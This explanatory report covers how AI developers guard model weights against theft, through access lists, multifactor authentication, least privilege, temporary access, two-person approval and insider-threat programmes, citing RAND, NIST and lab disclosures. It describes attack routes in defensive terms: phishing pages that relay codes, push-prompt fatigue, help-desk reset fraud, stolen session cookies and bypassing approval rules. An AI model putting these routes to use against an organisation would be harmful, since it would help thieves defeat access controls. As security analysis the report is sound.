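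Senior US officials also accuse Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy some of its abilities. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. Limits on staff access don't prevent it, because a company can distill a model without having its weights.

Some people want more weights to be public. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses an open letter on the importance of open-weight models. But support for open release is not a reason to tolerate theft. A developer can test a model before publishing it and hold it back if the results are alarming, but if the model is stolen, the thief decides for everyone whether to release it.

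Transformer argues that a gap of a few years between American and Chinese AI would be critical, especially if AI begins to speed up its own development. A model is usually most valuable to a thief when it is new, so a developer could give few people access at first and add more as equally capable models become public.

Developers who wait for a model that clearly merits protection may also start too late. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites RAND's work for the view that security against the most capable states could take many years to build, and concludes that developers need to begin early. The objection does hold for older models, though. If a rival has already published an equally good model, strict limits on a developer's own copy take up staff time and protect very little.

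### Know-how that leaks anyway

Another objection is that guarding the weights is pointless if a rival can learn how to make its own. OpenAI's staff have worried about this for years. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China’s leading AI lab". OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one does not contain the weights.

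Even if the know-how for training frontier models has already leaked, a company may lack the chips to use it. In comments that leaked in July 2026 and that Transformer reported, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Such a company could still run a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The shortage therefore makes finished weights more valuable to it than instructions for producing them.

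The reply is weaker when the rival has plenty of chips, as a large American competitor would. Such a rival might gain more from the know-how than from the weights, because it could build the know-how into its own models without having to hide a stolen file. To protect against that rival, a developer would do better to restrict access to its code and research notes, even though this would hinder its own research.

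### Control in fewer hands

A short access list also gives a few people more control over a powerful system. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a broader version of this objection in AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argues that secretly training an AI that could match the best humans at every cognitive task would raise the risks of losing control of it and of concentrating power.

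People with privileged access can do harm without stealing anything. Transformer's article on internal deployments points out that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public release, and that an insider might use one to organise a large cyberattack. If only a dozen people can use such a model, few colleagues can see what they ask it to do.

Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that found that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only thieves who got caught, so it doesn't measure how often colleagues notice such signs in general, but it does suggest that a developer loses some chance of spotting theft when it removes potential witnesses.

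A company can avoid part of this loss by letting more people see how the weights are used than can read the weights themselves. An auditor can check who opened a we file, when and why, without being able to open it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to each part of the model infrastructure and how they use it. The company can also tell staff that a model exists, what it can do and which teams are using it. Kokotajlo objects to secrecy about the system, and a company can be open about all of this while letting very few people copy the weights.

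Such a team protects better against a rogue researcher than against a rogue chief executive, because it works for the company's leaders. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of an organisation's executives agree to hand over sensitive material, often covertly. Cutting the researchers' access would not stop those executives, and it might remove the people best placed to object. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers confidentially submit detailed evidence about their insider defences to regulators, which would at least let people outside the company see some of the information.

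### Losing key people

Several people are enough to keep a task going when some of them fall ill or resign. If each person is unavailable 10% of the time and their absences are independent, three people are all away at once 0.1% of the time, and five are all away 0.001% of the time. Each additional person improves cover less than the one before, while the risk of theft keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of people with access. This is a reason to give several people access for each essential task, but not hundreds.

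Absences among the people with access may not be independent, since a competitor can hire a whole team in a week. Different tasks also need different skills. If only one of twenty people with access understands a task, the other nineteen can't cover for that person. A developer therefore has to train deputies for each task as well as check how many people have access.

A company that limits access may also want an emergency route for granting it when the usual approvers are away. RAND warns that alternative routes, including those for urgent access without the proper authorisation, often get less attention than the main login and are less secure. An intruder who finds one may get in without being on the list of people with access.

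## Multifactor authentication and where it stops helping

A short access list protects the weights only if the login system can distinguish the people on it from everyone else. Passwords alone do this badly because people reuse them, write them down and type them into convincing fake login pages (phishing), and anyone who learns one can use it from anywhere. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires more than a password to log in. It works well against strangers, and some forms work much better than others, but it does little to stop an employee who logs in with their own account.

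### Three kinds of proof

A factor is a kind of proof of identity. It can be something a person knows, such as a password or PIN; something they hold, such as a phone or security key; or a bodily trait, such as a fingerprint. MFA requires at least two different kinds, so two passwords don't qualify, and neither do a password and the answer to a security question. A program that records keystrokes or a fake login page with fields for both would capture them. A password and a phone are harder to steal together because the thief has to learn the password and get hold of the phone.

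*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Federal agencies have to follow them, and private companies may. The guidelines do not accept a biometric trait such as a face or fingerprint by itself, because it isn't a secret. Anyone can photograph a face, and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch. A biometric check can also match the wrong person, which the guidelines allow up to once in 10,000 comparisons. The user therefore has to present a physical device as well. The guidelines also exclude login codes sent by email, partly because a password may be all it takes to open the mailbox. The code would then prove only that someone knew two passwords.

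### How the common methods work

To log in with a text-message code, the user first types a username and password. The server then texts a random number, usually six digits long, to the phone number on file. The user types the number into the login page, and the server checks that it matches. Under NIST's rules, the code works only once and expires after ten minutes, and the server must disable the method after at most 100 wrong guesses in a row. Since there are a million six-digit codes, someone guessing has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in before the server disables the method.

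A text-message code proves that someone controls a phone number, but not that they have the phone. An attacker who persuades a mobile operator to move the number to another SIM card receives the codes instead. NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as a restricted method and advises services to check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending one.

An authenticator app doesn't need a message. When the user sets it up, usually by scanning a square barcode, the server and the app store the same secret key, K. From then on each can calculate the same code separately from K and the time. In the most common scheme they count the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970, call that number T, and compute:

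code = the last six digits of a number taken from HMAC(K, T)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key with a message so that nobody can feasibly recover the key from the result. The user copies the app's code into the login page, and the server checks it against its own calculation. Taking over the phone number no longer helps an attacker. But the server has to store every user's key K, and anyone who could read those keys could generate any employee's codes. The developer therefore also has to consider the insiders who administer the login system.

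A push prompt asks the user to approve a login by tapping a button on a registered phone. An attacker who already has the password can trigger one prompt after another until the user approves one to make them stop. Uber reported that an attacker got in this way in September 2022, when a contractor accepted one after several requests. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept a plain approve button. They require the user to transfer a number between the login page and the phone, for instance by typing the number shown on the login page into the phone. Picking the number from a short list does not count, because the user might guess correctly.

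With a hardware security key or a passkey, the user never handles a code. Both generally follow the FIDO standards, which an industry alliance maintains, and work like this:

1. At enrolment, the device generates a pair of mathematically linked keys for one site. It keeps the private key, sends the public key to the site, and ties the pair to the site's address.
2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the device along with the address of the site it is connected to.
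3. The user touches the device and usually enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. If the device has a private key for that address, it signs the challenge and the address.
4. The site uses the public key to confirm that the matching private key made the signature, and that the signature covers the site's own address and the challenge it has just sent.

The PIN or fingerprint is the second factor. The site stores a public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so a thief who copies the site's records cannot use them to log in.

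"Passkey" is a general name for this kind of credential. Many passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, so the private key exists on all of the user's devices, whereas a hardware security key never releases its private key. The difference hardly matters against a fake login page, but it matters to a developer that wants each login to depend on one physical key it issued.

### Why a fake page can relay a code

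Suppose an engineer follows a link to a copy of the company's login page at a slightly different address. She types her password, and a program behind the page immediately enters it on the real site. The real site sends her a code, or her app displays one. She types the code into the fake page, and the program passes that on too. Neither the password nor the code shows where she typed it, so the real site accepts both and lets the attacker in. A push prompt can fail in much the same way, because the attacker's login triggers a genuine prompt just when she expects one.

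When a user opens a fake login page, however convincing, the browser gives the hardware key the page's actual address. The key has no credential for that address, so it produces no signature. Even if it did, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. Temoshok and colleagues call a method phishing-resistant only if it protects the user "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", which rules out any code that a person types in.

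Attackers tried the relay on several technology companies in the summer of 2022. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported that three of its employees typed their passwords into the fake page, but the attackers could not get in because every employee had to use a hardware key. Twilio, a communications company, disclosed a breach the same week after similar messages fooled some of its staff. This difference is what one would expect from the protocol, though the two companies surely differed in other ways too.

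Security keys give this protection only if the site accepts no weaker login method. If the real site accepts a texted code under "try another way", the attacker can choose that option. A developer therefore has to give its staff keys and also turn off the weaker methods for their accounts.

### NIST's assurance levels

The guidelines sort logins into three authentication assurance levels (AALs).

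| Level | Proof required | Phishing-resistant method | Longest session before a new login |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor is enough | Not required | 30 days (recommended) |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The service must offer one | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Two different factors, including a private key that nobody can export | Required | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes without activity (recommended) |

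Both a password with a texted code and a synchronised passkey can meet AAL2, so a company's claim to meet AAL2 doesn't show whether its staff's logins can be phished. Federal agencies must go further and require phishing-resistant logins from their staff, contractors and partners. AAL3 excludes synchronised passkeys because synchronising them means exporting the private key.

### What field studies have measured

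The best-known measurements are from 2018 and 2022, and the companies that ran the accounts took part in both studies.

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), from Google and New York University, studied real attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018 in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. For most users, Google issued a challenge, a request for extra proof of identity, only when a login looked suspicious, for example because it came from a country new to the account. The researchers identified hijackers' logins using separate intelligence about attackers, then counted how many challenges the hijackers failed. The data covered 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular accounts, 214 in all.

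| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| App code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Both of two cases |

Google (2019) publicised the text-message results, including the finding that 100% of bots were blocked. Doerfler and colleagues caution that some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked and never tried to solve the challenge. They suggest that prompts did better than text messages because a prompt showed the user the type and location of the device logging in.

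The targeted attacks matter most to an AI developer, and in those, nearly a quarter of the text-message challenges failed to stop the attacker. The rates are per challenge, and an attacker can try again. Successful targeted attacks involved one to nine challenges. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, three attempts would give the attacker a 56% chance of getting in.

The perfect score for security keys is based on only about a dozen phishing challenges, judging by its margin of error of 28 percentage points. A method that failed one time in five would still stop a dozen in a row about 7% of the time. The way the protocol works is stronger evidence for keys than this score.

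Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied work accounts rather than personal ones in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service they studied and makes one of the apps they compared. Microsoft cannot inspect every account by hand, so they started with accounts that specialists had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. The specialists had confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among those without. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate what share of the true total the specialists had caught, and divided the confirmed counts by that share. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate drug use, which people tend to underreport.

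The compromise rate was 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without it, a 99.2% reduction in risk. The paper also states that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but so did about 99% of accounts without it. The 99.2% figure depends heavily on the sampling. Reviewers found ten times as many compromises without MFA as with it in the sample, but the estimate for the whole population is 119 times as many. The study also didn't assign MFA at random. Administrators who turn it on probably also install updates promptly, and the study can't separate those effects.

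A smaller analysis in the same study avoids some of these problems. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords and found 7,861 that had MFA and where an attacker had demonstrably tried the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. It failed in 1.66% of cases with text messages and just under 1% with Microsoft's app, whether the app displayed a code or sent a notification. The study gives no separate figure for hardware keys.

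Attackers have had years to adapt since these measurements, but they still attack passwords in bulk. In its *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025, Microsoft classed more than 97% of identity attacks as attacks on passwords. Even a texted code stops most of those. However, the attempts counted are mostly automated ones that take little effort, and a thief who wants one particular company's weights would not choose a method because it was common.

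The studies also counted only hijacked accounts, which excludes cases where an employee logs in properly and steals something. Linwei Ding's account at Google, for example, would not have counted as compromised. The percentages in both studies therefore don't measure how much MFA reduces theft by a developer's own staff.

### RAND's rules for logins

At SL1, RAND requires MFA on all devices and accounts with sensitive access, which it says usually combines a password with either a text message or an authenticator app. At SL2, it requires FIDO authentication or a hardware key for "sensitive interactions". These include direct access to the weights, work with code that can access them, and work with any code or settings that affect the system's security. Employees have to use the key for every such interaction, or at least whenever more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since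 they last used it.

Someone who takes over an engineer's open session would therefore have about a minute to start accessing the weights, compared with up to 12 hours under NIST's strictest level. But the rule applies only when an action starts, so a copying job that began with a proper touch of the key could run all night unless the developer also limits how long a task may run.

The list of sensitive interactions covers the weights and the systems that protect them, but not a support agent's access to users' conversations. A developer could therefore meet this part of SL2 while protecting those conversations with a code sent by text message.

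RAND recommends hardware keys at SL2, a security level that does not cover insider threats. SL3 keeps the keys and adds other controls to deal with insiders. When a company announces that all its staff now use hardware keys, outsiders learn something about how well it resists phishing, but almost nothing about how well it could stop theft by an employee.

How much MFA does about a particular theft depends on whether the thief has to get past a login, and under whose name.

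### An employee with a colleague's password

If an engineer has watched a colleague type a password, MFA stops the engineer from logging in with it, because the engineer doesn't have the colleague's key. This is useful inside a company, where people sit close together and some have much more access than others.

If a colleague lends someone their key and its PIN, or approves a prompt as a favour, MFA does not block the access, and the log records the wrong person. Temoshok and colleagues state that their authentication levels are not meant to prevent willing credential sharing, and that very few technical controls can detect it. A colleague of Ding's created a similar false record by scanning his badge for him.

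RAND prohibits sharing accounts and devices even at SL1, though people can break that rule. A security key that requires a fingerprint is harder to lend than one that requires a PIN, but its owner can still log in and then let somebody else use the keyboard.

### A stolen laptop with a live session

After a successful login, the server gives the browser a session secret, usually in a small file called a cookie. The browser sends the secret with every request so that the user does not have to log in again for each page, and the server treats any request containing it as coming from the user. Because MFA happens at login, it does not stop a thief who picks up an unlocked laptop while the user is still logged in.

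A thief may not need the laptop, because malicious software can copy the session secret to another machine. Thieves can also find session secrets in stored files. In 2023 Okta, which sells login systems to other companies, disclosed that an intruder had read files customers had uploaded for its support staff. Some contained session secrets, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five customers.

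Several remedies cover parts of this problem:

- Device checks let the server refuse any machine that the company does not manage or that lacks recent security updates. They can make a copied cookie useless on the thief's own computer, but a stolen company laptop would pass.
- Device-bound sessions replace the copyable secret with a private key in the laptop's protected storage, and the browser has to prove that it can use that key. Temoshok and colleagues describe one such specification as still emerging. It has the same limit, since the thief is holding the laptop.
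- Screen locks help with the laptop itself. RAND suggests locking after about 60 seconds without activity at SL1. At SL2 it wants employees to be able to report a lost device easily and without blame, so that the company can deactivate it remotely.
- Short sessions limit how long a thief can keep going.

Shortening sessions offers limited protection. AAL3 allows sessions of up to 12 hours, long enough to copy out two terabytes over a 370-megabit-per-second connection. Its 15-minute inactivity limit doesn't stop a thief who keeps the session busy.

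Requiring fresh authentication before sensitive actions protects the weights better. The session stays open for ordinary work, but the server requires the key again before anyone can access the weights, as in RAND's 60-second rule. A thief who has only the laptop then can't access them. If the owner left the key in the USB port, the thief still needs the PIN or fingerprint. A software agent that acts under a person's login complicates this, because there may be nobody present to touch the key. Developers can't require fresh authentication at every click, however. Temoshok and colleagues warn that constant requests push people into workarounds that weaken the login.

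### A help desk that resets the login

Employees lose phones and security keys, so companies need a way to let them back in. An attacker can phone the help desk, claim to be an employee with a new phone, and ask for a reset. If the help desk agrees, the attacker can enrol their own device and use it to pass the MFA check in place of the employee's. Hardware keys don't prevent this if the help desk can replace them on request.

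In July 2025 the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 Cognizant's agents reset passwords and MFA for a caller posing as an employee without checking the caller's identity, and that the attack that followed cost Clorox about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services.

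The remedy is to make recovering an account about as hard as logging in. To recover an AAL2 account, NIST requires one of these:

- two recovery codes that the user obtained by different methods, for example one saved on paper at enrolment and one sent to a registered address
- one recovery code plus another authenticator that the user still has
- a repeat of the original identity check

AAL3 accounts usually follow the same rules. If the original identity check was the strictest kind, done in person with a biometric sample, anyone recovering the account has to match that sample again. The service also has to notify the account's owner of every recovery, so a real employee can object, though perhaps not before an attacker has copied something.

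A company can check a reset request more easily than a public website can because it knows its staff. It can ask the employee to come to the office, or have a manager who knows the person confirm the request on a call that the manager places. It can also issue two keys at the start so that losing one doesn't require a reset. RAND is strictest at SL5, where it bars alternative access and any system for retrieving lost keys to the weights, and accepts that some keys may be lost for good.

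### An impostor with a genuine key

Authentication gives some assurance that the person logging in is the same one who logged in before, but it doesn't establish who that person is. If a company hires someone under a false identity and issues them a hardware key, every login is valid, and MFA only ties the impostor's actions to an account in someone else's name.

North Korean workers have taken remote jobs this way. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer. He used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The company noticed when his new work computer began loading malicious software, and said he had not gained access to its data. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such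 workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her house so the workers could operate them from abroad while appearing to be in the United States.

Device checks do little against an arrangement like Chapman's, because each laptop was a genuine company machine at an American address. A hardware key might not have stopped it either. Touching the key shows only that somebody is near the laptop, and the person who keeps the laptops can touch the key.

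The company has to check a new employee's identity at hiring, before it issues any equipment or credentials. It can examine original documents in person, compare the employee's face with those documents and with recordings of the interviews, and hand over the laptop and security key at the same meeting instead of posting them. Requiring some work at the office makes it harder for a different person to take over later. These measures take little effort for the few people who will have access to the weights.

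None of these checks would expose a recruit who uses their real name and hides who they work for. The state-trained applicants that RAND describes can have authentic documents, a real degree and good references.

### An engineer who copies files

Even when MFA works as intended, it does not prevent an authorised engineer from stealing files, but it does tie the copying to the engineer's account. A hardware key makes that link stronger than a password does, because the engineer cannot plausibly claim that someone guessed the password or phished the code. People who know this may be less inclined to steal.

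Good activity logs help only if someone reads them, as Google found with Ding's uploads. Requiring him to authenticate again before each sensitive action would not have helped much, since he could have touched his security key each time. To make such a theft difficult, a company has to limit what an engineer's own login permits or require a second person's approval.

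## Least privilege, temporary access and two-person approval

After an engineer logs in, authorisation rules determine what company material the account can reach. The company can keep those rules narrow, so that a dishonest employee can take little, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the weights. It can do both without knowing which employees are dishonest.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

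Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its current task needs. Someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice has to send it questions, so under this rule the tester's account can query the model but can't open the weight file. Deciding this separately for every employee would take a large company too long, so administrators usually bundle permissions into roles. A role for on-call engineers might let them restart servers and read error logs. Engineers get the role when they join the team and should lose it when they leave.

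Employees tend to accumulate access as they change teams. An engineer who moves from training to evaluation may keep her old role in case a former colleague needs help, and after three moves she can have more access than anyone intended. Employees complain quickly when they have too little access but have no reason to mention having too much. At SL2, RAND therefore recommends that the security team track what each person, device and program can access, and frequently remove unnecessary permissions.

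Separation of duties divides a sensitive process between people so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the engineer who writes the code that guards the weights should not also be able to approve and install it. Whoever administers the weight storage should not administer its logs, because someone who controlled both could copy a file and then delete the evidence. A start-up with three infrastructure engineers may not have enough people to divide the work this way.

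### Access that expires

Even a narrow permission is a risk when nobody is using it. If the permission is permanent, someone who hijacks the employee's account can use it at any hour. With just-in-time access, an employee requests permission for a stated purpose, and the permission expires automatically. If an engineer works on a weight file for four hours a week and has permission only during those hours, a hijacker could open the file with her account only about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, the hijacker would have to file a request that a colleague might question.

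Expiring access helps less if the engineer herself is the thief, because she can request it during working hours like anyone else. But she has to give a written reason each time, and an odd request is easier to notice than one more use of a permission she has always had. RAND's SL3 benchmark rules out persistent access. People have to renew their permissions periodically, and they might work on sensitive code through a web page instead of keeping copies on their own machines.

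"Break-glass" access is an emergency route for engineers to use when the approvers are away. A well-designed route lets the on-call engineer in without waiting, but it immediately alerts several people and expires within an hour or two, and someone reviews every use the next morning. Without the alerts, a thief would choose this route over normal approval. If engineers use it every week, their colleagues stop paying attention to the alerts, and the company probably needs an approver on the night shift.

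### One request from start to finish

Suppose a model's predictions suddenly get worse during a training run, and an engineer suspects that the latest checkpoint, the copy of the weights saved an hour earlier, contains corrupt values.

She files a request to read the checkpoint for two hours, with a link to the fault report. The access system prompts her to touch her security key and checks her role, which allows her to request access to the checkpoint but not to open it.

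The request goes to a colleague on the training team, because someone from another department could check little more than whether she had filled in the form. Her colleague can see the same graphs, so he knows that the fault is real and that inspecting the checkpoint is a sensible next step. He asks whether summary statistics for each layer would be enough, since they might show the corruption without giving her the file. She says she has already tried them, and he approves the request with his own key.

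The access system then issues a temporary credential that lets her read that one checkpoint, on one machine, until 11 p.m. If she has not finished by then, she has to ask again. The system records the commands she runs, the files she opens and the amount of data that leaves the machine. The records go to storage that accepts new entries but allows no edits, which RAND requires for sensitive interactions from SL2 upwards.

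The next day, a member of the security team compares the record with her stated reason. Opening three layers and plotting their values fits that reason, but reading the whole file and compressing it does not. The reviewer has to know enough about training to tell the difference. At SL3, RAND asks for ongoing human review of a sample of sensitive interactions, along with automatic alerts for signs such as unusually long connections or a jump in data volume.

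An engineer who intended to steal the file could pass almost every step, because a real fault gives her a good reason to ask for access. The approver can confirm the fault but not what else she intends to do. Whether she can copy the file during her two hours of access depends on the software she has to use to read it.

### What a second approver adds

If one person can take the weights alone, a theft needs only one thief. If each access also needs the agreement of a second person who would refuse a thief, it needs two. Assume again that each of n people independently turns thief with probability p in a given year. The probability that at least two do is:

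1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The formula subtracts the chance that nobody turns thief and the chance that exactly one person does. With an illustrative p of 0.1%, it gives these results:

| People with access | At least one thief | At least two thieves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% | about 100 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% | about 40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% | about 20 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | about 2.4 |

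Two-person approval helps far more when few people have access. If n people have access and each has a probability p of being a thief, the chance that a short list includes at least two thieves is roughly (np)²/2, so halving the list cuts that chance to about a quarter of what it was. With 1,000 people and a p of 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 26%, so a developer that adds approvals without shortening the list gains little.

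The table overstates the danger in one respect, because two thieves on the same list may not know about each other. Even if they do, a thief with one accomplice has a 1 in 49 chance of getting that person as approver when the access system picks at random from the other 49 people. This is a good reason not to let engineers choose their own approvers. Random selection helps less if only a few colleagues understand the task well enough to judge the request, because the thief can then guess who will get it.

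Two-person approval also makes recruitment harder for an intelligence service, because it needs two recruits instead of one. If it makes ten independent approaches a year, each with a 2% chance of success, it has an 18% chance of recruiting at least one person but only a 1.6% chance of recruiting at least two. But the approaches would not stay independent for long, because the first recruit could tell the service who usually approves requests and what might tempt them.

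### How approval fails

These figures assume that an honest approver always stops a thief. If approvers instead let through half of all dishonest requests, the chance that at least one of 50 people gets such a request approved without an accomplice is about 2.5% a year, roughly twenty times the 0.12% in the table. If they let through only one in ten, the chance is still 0.5%. When the access list is short, inattentive approvers are therefore a greater risk to a developer than two thieves working together.

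Approvers have little reason to stay attentive. Fifty people who each make two requests a week generate 5,200 a year. At the assumed rate, one of the fifty becomes a thief about every 20 years, so an honest approver could see only legitimate requests for an entire career. Approving requests becomes a habit, especially when refusing one annoys a colleague. The security team could occasionally file a false request to see whether anyone refuses it, similar to the fake phishing messages that RAND recommends sending to staff at security level SL2. The team should also investigate refusals, because if approvers wrongly accept one in ten of a thief's requests, a thief who can try ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved.

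An attentive approver may still believe a lie, or approve one thing while the engineer does another. If he agrees to let her "inspect layer 12" but her credential lets her run any program, his approval does very little to limit what she runs. A stricter system shows him the exact program and runs only that version. He then has to read it carefully, which is hard if it is 2,000 lines long and harder if his manager is asking.

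Administrators can get around an approval rule by changing it. Edward Snowden, who copied a large number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency, was a systems administrator working for a contractor. In June 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass multi-party authorisation of security-relevant code, whether through a "force submit" button, by opening files directly, or through an existing flaw. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay prevents someone who has taken over two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

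### What RAND recommends

Under the SL3 benchmark, at least two people have to approve an update to sensitive code. To copy the full weights, for instance to a new data centre, an employee needs approval each time from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance. Other sensitive actions have to wait for a review by security staff, which RAND accepts may cause a significant delay.

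The higher levels extend the idea to physical access. At SL4, neither one person nor a pair can enter the protected area without further approval or validation, so two conspirators can no longer get in by themselves. At SL5, even people with full authorisation cannot interact with the system alone. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures at these levels that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

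### What laboratories say they do

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its arrangements in the most detail. Its July 2023 statement, *Frontier Model Security*, called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI systems. The company said in a May 2025 report on its new protections that it had put this into practice. Employees who need access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and obtain authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also assigns roles by least privilege and requires additional reviews for some code changes. According to the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company has more than 100 security controls.

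The ASL-3 standard, a level on Anthropic's own scale, covers "basic" insiders, whom a footnote defines as people with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope. That includes an engineer who can file a request like the one for the checkpoint, even though two-party control surely makes theft harder for her too. Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so at least some existed in 2025.

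Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has separate sections on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports. According to Blockchain News, one goal in the roadmap is to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse them for insider threats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters (groups of linked machines).

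The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some passages, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections, but all full-time employees get the complete text. This lets staff hold the company to its plans, and it also lets a thief on the staff study them. RAND would keep more from employees. It suggests that most of them should not know which honeypots, such as fake copies of the weights that trigger an alarm when someone opens them, are in use. (Many of its experts thought honeypots ineffective anyway.)

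OpenAI described a similar approval system in June 2024, in which access to storage holding model weights required approval from more than one party and permissions for sensitive resources expired automatically. The company also used GPT-4 to suggest suitable roles so that employees would not request more access than they needed. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, proposed a level of protection that would bar anyone outside the core research team from accessing raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need. This was a plan for future models, not a description of the company's existing practice.

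All of these accounts come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's 2025 chapter on security omits the number of people who can request access and the share of requests that approvers refuse. Outsiders would need the first figure to judge whether Anthropic's approvals resemble the 50-person row of the table or the 1,000-person row, and the second to judge whether approvers ever refuse a request.

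### What an insider-threat programme does

Each approval covers one action, whereas an insider-threat programme monitors people from hiring to departure. It combines information that the personnel, legal and security departments would otherwise hold separately. RAND requires such a programme at SL3 and refers developers to guidance from US government agencies.

It starts with vetting, which for RAND means background checks on all employees as well as the six-monthly screening of people with sensitive access.

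Monitoring covers what people do on company systems. For example, an analyst might ask why an engineer who works on the chatbot's design has started opening files about training hardware. RAND also recommends teaching employees how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and telling them that the company monitors work with the weights. It notes that having employees sign a statement about the consequences of a breach appears to increase awareness and compliance.

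Offboarding means ending someone's access when they leave. The company collects laptops and keys, checks recent activity for unusual copying, and finds and disables every account, including those with outside services. In April 2022 the payments company Block disclosed that a former employee had downloaded reports about customers of its Cash App Investing service after leaving. The employee had needed those reports for the job. Block contacted about 8.2 million current and former customers about the incident.

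### Does it catch thieves?

The evidence is thin, and the US Department of Defense figure on warning signs doesn't show how many thefts a programme detects. Long experience with vetting isn't entirely reassuring either. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, whom RAND describes as the most damaging spy in the FBI's history. Both worked for organisations that took vetting far more seriously than a technology company does.

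OpenAI's security team found the hidden recorder during a routine sweep of the kind RAND recommends. Anthropic, however, learned of misuse by contractors from an outside tip in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string that lets a program use the company's models. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this route to the models had been open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

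Detection is also difficult because thieves are rare. Suppose a monitoring system performs excellently, flagging 90% of thieves and only 1% of honest employees in a year. In a company of 1,000 people with one thief, it would flag about ten honest employees and probably the thief, so at best one in eleven flagged employees would be a thief. If the system monitored only 50 people, it would flag an honest person about once every two years, and investigators could look into each case carefully and quietly.

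### Privacy and trust

The main objection to monitoring everybody is that it can harm honest employees like those ten. An investigation can damage a career even if it finds nothing, and people who know this may avoid unusual but legitimate work. The objection applies much less to a log of who opened the weights than to software that reads private messages or scores an employee's mood. A developer can limit the intrusion by saying what it collects, deleting records that nobody needs, and keeping the most demanding checks for the few people who can copy the weights. RAND does this at SL4, where only people with direct access to the weights are subject to a scheme modelled on the one for US nuclear weapons personnel.

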